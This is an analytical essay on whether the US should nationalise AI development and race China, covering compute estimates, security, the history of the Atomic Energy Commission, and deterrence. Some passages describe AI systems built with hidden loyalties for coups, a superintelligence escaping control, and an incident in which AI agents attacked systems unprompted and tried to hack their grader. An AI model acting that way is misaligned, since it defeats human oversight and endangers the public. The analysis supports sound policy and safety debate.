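Convergence Analysis, a research group, expects the US government to increase its control over AI companies gradually as its worries grow. The group's paper *Soft Nationalization* describes thirteen kinds of control that the government could combine, including oversight of daily operations, limits on customers, vetting of staff, classification of research and the purchase of shares. The government would take over the companies only as a last resort, because seizing firms worth trillions of dollars would be ruinously expensive and provoke years of litigation. One reader replied that these obstacles would matter much less if officials became very frightened of superintelligence.

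The events of 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes three stages of escalation. The government first demands information, then requires its approval for some training or releases, and finally brings companies into classified work and directs some of their computing capacity. It would seriously consider a full takeover only after those measures failed or a crisis struck. Even so, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

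Officials use the Manhattan Project comparison loosely. When President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, he claimed that it had similar urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI could speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials. Leading AI companies joined as partners and kept control of their own models. The programme gives the government no new control over how anyone builds frontier AI.

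Advocates on the left call for public ownership. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that "oligarchs" shouldn't control it. Senator Bernie Sanders had already introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in June. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and use the voting rights to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

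Trump also showed interest in government stakes in AI companies that month, and his administration already owned part of the chipmaker Intel. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) mocked Republicans who had called Democrats socialists and now supported public ownership. But a small stake mostly gives a government a share of the profits, while Sanders wants a stake with enough votes to overrule the management.

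### What a national programme could buy

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how much compute such a programme could assemble. Berg and Ho wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, and the Apollo programme 0.8%. In 2025 those shares came to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. They calculated what the larger sum would buy over three years, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training:

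$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44\times10^{11}) \times (2.2\times10^{10}) \times (8.64\times10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2\times10^{29}$$

The first term is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The second adds up three years of purchases, assuming each year's chips give 30% more computing per dollar. The third is the annual budget in dollars, and the fourth is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys. The last three terms cover a 100-day training run, chips that achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, and a doubling in speed from less precise arithmetic.

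For their second method, Berg and Ho projected how many chips American companies would own by the end of 2027 and imagined one project using them all. That gave the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their overall estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought a determined government could supply it.

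Private spending has since overtaken these budgets. At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Not all of this goes on AI, but the total is at least twice the budget of an Apollo-sized programme. The government's main contribution would therefore be to pool the companies' chips. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. Their estimated date is now optimistic because it assumed three years of buying, starting in 2025. A programme that began in 2027 would have to take over chips that companies already use to serve customers.

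### Would the weights be safer?

Security is the most common argument for a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or other access inside them. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. In his design, the government would vet researchers closely, monitor them constantly, restrict their freedom to leave and guard the data centres.

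Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, is less certain. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on security. But the project would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it sooner and try harder. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

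Forethought distinguishes between the actors who might steal model weights. Better security would stop many weaker states and criminal groups, whose motive to steal them would change little if American companies merged. China is far more capable of stealing them, and a merger would strengthen its motive. A national project would therefore probably do more to keep powerful AI from terrorists than from China.

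The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for keeping a government programme secret. It had guards, fences, censored mail and an army general in charge, but two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, still gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design.

### Would the racing stop?

A merger would reduce competition between American companies. If four of the five teams in the example from *Racing to the Precipice* were American and merged, the risk of disaster would fall from 80% to 50%. A government project would also avoid the antitrust problem, since its managers could order a delay that competing companies might not be allowed to agree on.

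The true gain may be smaller. Forethought points out that teams inside one project might still compete, and that regulation could restrain separate companies. A merged project would also lose the reasons competition gives companies to publish safety research and expose each other's mistakes.

The remaining 50% in the example comes from the race with the foreign rival, and a national project could make that race worse. According to Forethought's analysis, pooling American compute might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead has room to slow down later. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a bigger gap does make the leader more willing to pause, but it also makes the laggard more willing to race. China might respond by pooling its own compute, stealing more aggressively or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy might also slow the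 American project. Forethought tentatively concludes that a national project would probably intensify the race with China.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, doubt the United States would win that kind of race. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that China excels at huge construction projects, citing its plans to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and its electricity generation, which is growing five times as fast as America's. They prefer a public, civilian programme like Apollo, which would pay for safety research, education, power plants and practical uses of AI in medicine and schools. They hope China would find a peaceful scientific programme less threatening.

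An open programme would probably alarm Beijing less than a secret one, but the Apollo comparison proves less than its proponents suggest. President Kennedy chose the moon because he thought the United States could beat the Soviet Union there. He proposed a joint landing in September 1963, but after his death Congress barred NASA from spending money on one without congressional approval. Landing on the moon also gave nobody control over anyone else, whereas an AGI programme might, even if its managers had peaceful intentions.

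Beijing's response to an American national project would depend partly on what it thinks of the companies now. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington won't let private values override national security. Beijing has so far preferred to steer its own companies through funding, standards and access to compute, because a takeover might drive away the researchers it depends on. American analysts nonetheless often assume that these companies are effectively state laboratories. Beijing might change its approach if American laboratories crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private firms, and an American national project could easily give the impression that they had.

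### Would the government slow down when it should?

Aschenbrenner argues that somebody has to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety. He imagines officials who get ambiguous test results on a new model and have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Competing companies would all have to agree to the delay, whereas a single project could decide in a day. He admits he isn't confident the government would choose well.

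One reason to doubt that a nationalised programme would govern AI better is that it would be politically hard to stop. If Congress spends hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China, the project's directors will find it hard to justify stopping. The Manhattan Project continued after the danger that had justified it disappeared. Most of its scientists had joined for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left within weeks, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist who resigned on grounds of conscience. The work then sped up, and the United States tested its first bomb more than two months after Germany surrendered.

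Some of the scientists who stayed tried to change how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, under the physicist James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust and start a nuclear arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place to observers from other countries. Four senior physicists whom the government consulted replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In July Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and the project's head, General Leslie Groves, held it until 1 August. Truman was abroad, and as far as historians can tell he never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

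An open debate might have ended the same way, since the war with Japan had given the bomb a new purpose and 85% of Americans approved of its use in a Gallup poll that August. But the scientists who disagreed had to send their objections through the people they disagreed with, because secrecy kept them from going to anyone else. Truman had learned the details only in April, when he became president. Aschenbrenner cites the ignorance of Congress and the vice president as a mistake to avoid, though a few congressional leaders did know because the project needed their help to hide its budget. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the officials in charge.

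AI researchers today are much freer to speak publicly. In September 2026, according to Ackerman, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. On a classified project, either of them might have lost their security clearance or been prosecuted for saying this. A government that wanted to hear its own researchers' warnings would have to protect people who took them to Congress or to an outside inspector.

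### Would it be more democratic?

Aschenbrenner's best argument for a national project is that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, it shouldn't be under the control of "a random CEO". In democracies, elected governments control the armed forces, and constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept that arrangement stable for a long time. The structures that AI companies designed to restrain themselves have done much worse. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

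He is right that a company's board is a poor substitute for a constitution. But one of the safeguards he relies on is that a president can't seize power without the help of thousands of soldiers and officials, and some of them would refuse. Advanced AI could do their work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger for Forethought in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take over a country:

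- AI systems could replace human staff and obey whoever heads the government or the company.
- Somebody could build hidden loyalties into a system, so that it appears to serve the public until its real master needs it.
- A few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, to hack or to develop weapons.

All three are possible at a private company, and Aschenbrenner himself thinks a chief executive might one day be able to overthrow the government. But a single national project would make the second and third easier. Forethought points out that there would be no competitor with similar systems, no commercial reason to sell the best models and fewer independent experts who could spot a hidden loyalty. The project would also be much closer to the president, who, unlike a company, already commands the army and the police.

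The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why AI companies separate from the government can be useful to citizens. If Claude had belonged to the Pentagon, Hegseth could have removed the ban on using it for mass surveillance of Americans with an internal order. No company could have refused, nobody would have had an obvious right to sue, and the public might never have heard about the change.

Sanders's design divides power better than Aschenbrenner's does. Congress would draw up a list of candidates for a seven-member commission, the president would pick from it, and several companies would survive. But the commission would hold half the stock of every large AI company, so the companies would be less independent of one another than they appeared. The commission's independence would depend on whether the president could dismiss its members. In May 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Trump to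 remove members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

After the war, Congress tried to put the atomic programme under democratic control. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the army in January 1947. The Senate confirmed its five civilian members, a committee of scientists advised it, and a joint committee of Congress had unusually strong powers to supervise it. A careful supporter of nationalised AI might ask for a similar arrangement today.

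The arrangement gave dissenters a hearing. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Truman overruled them three months later. He had the right to do so, but the public had heard little of the argument. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, and its charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

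That same year Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to promote the industry and to regulate it. These duties conflicted, because a strict safety rule could delay reactors that the AEC had spent years encouraging companies to build. The joint committee did little to resolve the conflict, because its members were some of nuclear power's keenest supporters. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the AEC's licensing rules gave environmental harm less attention than a new law required. At public hearings that began the next year, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the evidence behind its standards for emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor's core from melting.

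In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and weapons. The split came twenty years after Congress had given the AEC these conflicting roles, and it needed pressure from courts, outside scientists and public hearings. If the same officials had to build superintelligence before China and also decide whether it was safe, they would face a sharper version of this conflict, without the AEC's chance to watch how a reactor behaved over several years before licensing a bigger one.

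### Who would get the benefits?

Of these designs, only public ownership would directly change who gets the money. Sanders's office values the proposed fund at $7 trillion. A 5% dividend would be $350 billion a year, or slightly more than $1,000 per American. If half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, buying them outright would cost about $14 trillion, roughly two years of federal spending. Sanders avoids that bill by calling the transfer a tax. The companies would surely argue in court that it was a seizure, for which the government would have to pay them.

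The dividend could also recreate the AEC's conflict. The commission is supposed to slow AI down when the public interest requires it, but any delay that hurt the companies' profits could reduce everyone's annual payment. Alaska, which Sanders's office mentions as a model, has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-revenue fund since 1982, and its politicians have found that cutting it is unpopular.

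The benefits of AI include access to good models as well as money. Forethought argues that competition gives companies a strong reason to sell good models cheaply and soon, which a single project would lack. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but officials could withdraw permission whenever they liked. Aschenbrenner expects civilian products to flourish once the dangerous period is over, and gives the example of Boeing, which built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. That precedent is encouraging about the long run, but less so for people who lose their jobs or political influence while the government keeps the best systems for itself.

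None of this does much for people outside the United States. Sanders's dividend would go only to Americans. Aschenbrenner would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own, as the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power in the 1950s, but those countries would have little say in the rules.

### What the answer depends on

For the most centralised design, in which American companies merge under government direction, the likely effects on the five problems are:

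| Problem | Likely effect | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Unclear. Companies would no longer race each other, but China would probably speed up. | A safety regulator outside the project that could order a delay |
| Misuse | Some improvement, because fewer people could steal or use the strongest models | Open-weight models from elsewhere that catch up |
| Concentrated power | Much worse | Independent courts, an informed Congress and at least one other capable developer |
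| War between states | Probably worse | A civilian project that foreign inspectors could examine |
| Unfair benefits | Could go either way at home, with little improvement abroad | Legal rights to a share of the profits and to use the models |

Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. That seems right for a merged project. The government could require tighter security, the most certain benefit, without a merger, whereas the most certain cost comes from merging.

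Softer forms of control therefore look better. The government could keep several companies separate while protecting them from spies, requiring them to share safety research and setting a common limit on how fast they train new models. The companies could still expose each other's failures and take the government to court. But the events of 2026 show that soft control can also be secret and arbitrary. Congress would have to write the rules down, let courts review decisions quickly, and let outside auditors such as METR report to it without approval from the company or the White House.

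Aschenbrenner objects that regulation would be too slow. In an intelligence explosion the situation might change every week, and he compares managing it to fighting a war. If he is right about the speed, a single chain of command would decide faster than a regulator, but Congress and the courts would also be too slow to restrain the people in command. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and has seen no plan that answers this well enough. The checks would have to be working before the project became that powerful, and some would have to be run by people with their own capable AI systems.

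## Would victory by one state settle the problem?

People who disagree about whether the government should take over AI development often agree that the United States must stay ahead of China. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The most careful arguments for winning come from people who also fear superintelligence and think a winner would be best placed to make it safe.

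### The case for winning

Part of the case is military. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with far better technology beat Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground campaign. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, imagines powerful AI as a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, which could assign 10 million to military strategy, another 10 million to making drones, and so on. A nation three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

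The political argument is that dictators have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove this limit. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that describes two scenarios for AI leadership, makes this argument and concludes that it matters whether democracies or the Chinese Communist Party build the strongest systems first. According to the essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, Amodei has warned of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" in which the state can see everything anyone does.

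Anthropic also thinks a big American lead would make AI safer. In a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to skip tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Chinese developers appear to take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic wants Washington to tighten export controls and stop distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). It thinks these measures might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

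The plan is to get well ahead, then use some of the lead to work on safety instead of racing at full speed, and write the rules from a position of strength. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark told Congress on Anthropic's behalf that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because safety had to be right too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow down, but added that democracies could slow only by as much as they led Chinese projects. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls this condition "the China clause".

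Both men stand to profit from an American lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to pace it. Aschenbrenner founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University. Their interests don't make them wrong, but they are a good reason to check the premises:

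- Superintelligence is near.
- It gives whoever has it a decisive strategic advantage.
- The lead lasts long enough to use.
- The winner can control its AI.
- The winner uses its power well.

### Is superintelligence near?

In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect it within a decade. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that one or two more years of existing trends would probably be enough to produce his "country of geniuses". By September he thought progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed its own threshold for automated research, which makes this premise much easier to believe than it was in 2023.

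Superintelligence could arrive soon and still take years to change the balance of power. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research. But they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much of war and diplomacy is open-ended, with strategies that can't be checked like a mathematical proof.

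### How does a lead in models become domination?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which is technological and other advantages that would let their holder "achieve complete world domination". Advocates of winning the race usually describe a smaller advantage. Amodei, for example, has written of "robust military superiority", which a state could have without being able to make a rival obey.

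Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways superintelligence might produce an advantage. It might invent a "wonder weapon" that gets past cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems, or it might raise productivity so much that the winner's economy outgrows everyone else's.

Bauschard asks how a lead in models would become either of these. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories and a population that uses AI more. A higher benchmark score doesn't produce drones either, since people still have to find the minerals, generate the power, make the parts and train the units. Bauschard suggests a much better test than comparing models, which is to look for a particular capability that the other side can't detect, counter or recover from, such as a cyberattack on its weapons.

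Anthropic partly accepts this. It counts domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience as separate fronts of the competition, and thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. But it also argues that a government could field some new capabilities within weeks, including autonomous targeting, coordinating drone swarms and finding software flaws. It has good evidence for the last of these, because the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

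Military hardware takes longer to develop than cyber capabilities. Fearon (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Factories would still have to build the drones and the armed forces would have to learn to use them, which would take thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and know different facts. A state with a lead in models would therefore probably gain cyber power first, and the ability to defeat a large country much later.

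### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

Even a much stronger army might not be enough against China, because China has nuclear weapons. The political scientist Fearon argues that superintelligence would probably not let a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and it hasn't given them up under American pressure. Fearon compares a war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more may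 win. The winner of an AI race would still face this kind of contest, even if its economy grew enormously.

The winning state could escape nuclear deterrence only if AI let it destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop almost all of them from arriving. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could make this harder by adding decoys. A cyberattack on command systems might work for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the rival recovered, and states can isolate these systems further from outside networks.

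A perfect missile defence wouldn't solve the problem either, because a state can deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. It could smuggle small devices into the other country, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

Fearon admits that all this would fail against an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he objects to arguments that give AI any power the writer can imagine. He argues that if AI could do anything, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to set superintelligence aside on the grounds that it is hard to define. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that humans guessing how a superintelligence might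 disarm a nuclear state could be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

Fearon's argument is strong against conquest, at least for AI systems only somewhat beyond human ability, but weaker against other kinds of dominance. Nuclear weapons protect a state's most vital interests, but China could keep its territory and still lose its export markets, its friends and most of its influence. There is some precedent for how little a military monopoly can achieve. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 even though the United States was the only nuclear power.

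This makes total victory look both less likely and less attractive. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner won't "rule the world", and if AGI undermines deterrence, it is a grave threat to international security whoever wins. An advocate of winning could fairly answer that American dominance would still be better than Chinese dominance, but a nuclear-armed state that thought it was about to lose its deterrent would have an unusually strong reason to attack before that happened.

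### Three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in racing to superintelligence: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI.

At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States, although American companies have a large advantage in chips for now. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But in May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead in models at only "at least several months", and blamed distillation and gaps in export controls for keeping it so short. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a winner could completely dominate the losers, partly because espionage could soon wipe out its lead.

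A race could lead to war in several ways. A state that is falling behind might hand over decisions about nuclear weapons to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system for nuclear retaliation. States also can't count AI systems as they count missiles, so two rivals might both expect to win. One of them might not know that hackers had already compromised its forces. Even a clear American lead might be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

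Victory would end a state's risk of losing to its rival, and total victory might also end the risk of war between them. The winner could still lose control of its AI, because winning requires building and using the system that might escape. Beating China wouldn't change the goals that system learned in training. If the winner cut corners to finish first, its alignment problem could be worse than if it had come second.

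One success also wouldn't end the problem, because the winner would presumably go on building more capable systems, and each of them could fail in a new way. Rendall and colleagues worry that a first success might make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped human control could put itself at the top.

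Amodei's writing makes it hard to assume that an American winner would keep control. In the passage on China that Bauschard quotes, he says Chinese projects would run "alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". But the same essay describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, and he says milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

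Bauschard accuses Amodei of treating AI as uncontrollable when he writes about safety and as an obedient weapon when he writes about China. This is slightly unfair, since Amodei says China might dominate democracies *if* it avoided losing control. But he needs to apply a similar condition to the United States.

### Could a winner afford to slow down?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue that a comfortable lead would give the leading country time to deal with the danger of losing control. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead of China and both are advancing at the same speed. If the United States stops, China catches up in 18 months. If it halves its speed, China catches up in 36 months, but by then the United States has made only the progress it would have made in 18 months at full speed. Either way, the United States can delay its own progress by a total of 18 months before it loses its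 lead.

Amodei thinks the risk would fall greatly if companies had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment. That is about as long as the lead Anthropic hopes the United States can secure. A leader that delayed that long would end up in the neck-and-neck race with China that Anthropic considers dangerous. If its lead were only several months, it couldn't delay that long without falling behind.

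The plan might still work if the lead turned out to be longer or the alignment problem easier. Several other things would also have to be true:

- The leader would have to know how far ahead it was, which the United States didn't in the missile race of the 1950s.
- China would have to be unable to steal or copy the leader's best work during the delay.
- All the leading American companies would have to slow down together, which would probably take a law.
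- Researchers would have to be able to tell when the system was safe enough to continue. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report raised doubts about whether current methods are good enough.
- The officials in charge would have to want to slow down.

The last of these has some theoretical support, because the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model pauses once its lead is large enough. Real governments have been less willing to pause. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles even after it discovered that it was ahead in the missile race. On 8 September 2026, when American models were ahead, Bessent, who was leading American talks with Beijing, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. He was apparently less willing to use the lead than Amodei, whose rule allows a country that is ahead to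 slow down somewhat without waiting for China.

If one state won so completely that no rival could catch up, it could spend decades on safety. But it would first need a decisive advantage, which the argument for winning assumes would come from superintelligence. The winner would therefore have to build and rely on the dangerous system before it had time to make it safe. A lead without superintelligence avoids this problem, but rivals could still catch up, so the time for safety work would again be limited. Anthropic says that the competition has no finish line, in which case the leader may never be able to relax safely.

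### Would a single decision-maker be safer?

Victory might also end arms races for good. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent AI.

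Bostrom takes the idea seriously mainly because a singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers can't. A singleton would never face a prisoner's dilemma over weapons, because it would have nobody to arm against. It could ban a dangerous technology everywhere, protect resources that competing states would use up, and stop competition from rewarding whoever is most ruthless. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with no competitors would choose the highest level of safety, because it would win anyway.

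This is a good argument that a singleton *could* act wisely, but not that it would. It could still be impatient for the benefits of superintelligence, or wrong about whether its AI was safe. With several independent powers, one might notice another's mistake or resist a system that had escaped. Bostrom recognises that all of civilisation would depend on the singleton, so if it went bad, nobody outside it could put things right.

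Winning the AI race wouldn't by itself make a country a singleton. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, China and Russia would remain independent powers, and the coordination problems would remain too. Under Bostrom's definition, states could also create a singleton without anyone winning, by agreeing to give a joint institution enough power to enforce its rules on all of them.

### What would victory mean for everyone else?

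Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies rather than rule by the United States alone. Its members would share chips, safety standards, defence and the economic benefits of AI, while denying chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries. They would keep authority over their own affairs but have to reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally all eventually would. This would be much better for Brazil or Kenya than an American monopoly, although the founders would write the standards before most countries had a say.

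It doesn't look like a good deal to Beijing. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's September essay, which also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China. China has its own reasons to want rules to prevent a loss of control over AI. But if those rules come with a plan to keep China permanently behind, Chinese leaders can easily dismiss the whole package as an attempt to contain them.

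Rules that favour the states that write them can still do some good. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and most others agreed not to build any. In return, those others got benefits including help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. India refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. An AI winner that wanted others to follow its rules willingly would have to offer them real benefits and accept some limits on itself.

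The winner's own citizens would need protection too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Amodei's warning in January 2026 that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were ready. In his June essay, he is just as worried about democratic governments and AI companies. American law, for example, still lets the government buy people's personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. He wants Congress to close that loophole and ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He also wants courts or a review panel to be able to switch such weapons off, and anyone facing government action to have access to AI as capable as the government's.

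A democracy is still a safer winner than a dictatorship. American courts have ruled against the Pentagon over AI, and voters can remove a government, whereas Chinese citizens have no comparable protection. But, as with a national programme, these checks depend partly on people AI could replace. Congress can pass the safeguards Amodei wants without waiting for a victory over China, and they would probably be harder to impose on a government that had just won.

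## Could the rivalry end in sabotage or war, and what would that settle?

The closer one state comes to winning the AI race, the more reason its rival has to stop it by force. The rival might secretly sabotage a training run or bomb a data centre. Some strategists fear that the race will end this way, while others hope that the threat of sabotage could keep both sides from building superintelligence.

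### Why a shift in power can cause a war

War is destructive, so two states that roughly agree on who would win should both prefer a deal. In 1995 James Fearon explained why they may still fight when one is growing stronger. He later argued that AI won't undo nuclear deterrence.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by going to war. Today A has a 70% chance of winning, but in a few years B's growing strength will cut this to 20%. Fighting now is worth 60 to A (70 − 10) and 20 to B (30 − 10), so both would be better off with a deal that gave A 70 and B 30. But in a few years, fighting will be worth only 10 to A (20 − 10). B could then break the deal and offer A slightly more than 10, and A would have to accept. Fearon called this a commitment problem, because B can't credibly promise today that it won't use its strength later. Unless A cares mostly about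 the next few years, it does better to fight now.

If nuclear weapons raise the damage A suffers in a war from 10 to 80, fighting now is worth −10 to A, which is worse than losing the whole prize without a fight. But if A's leaders believe that their country's survival is at stake, they might value the prize at 1,000. Fighting now would then be worth 620, and waiting only about 120.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects a steep decline that it can't otherwise prevent. One of his main cases is Germany in 1914, whose generals thought that by about 1917 Russia would be too strong to beat. Historians still disagree about how much this fear explains the war.

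States have also let dangerous shifts in power happen. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in 1949, although some Americans wanted to. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied attacking China's nuclear sites, but President Johnson decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### Would AI make leaders attack?

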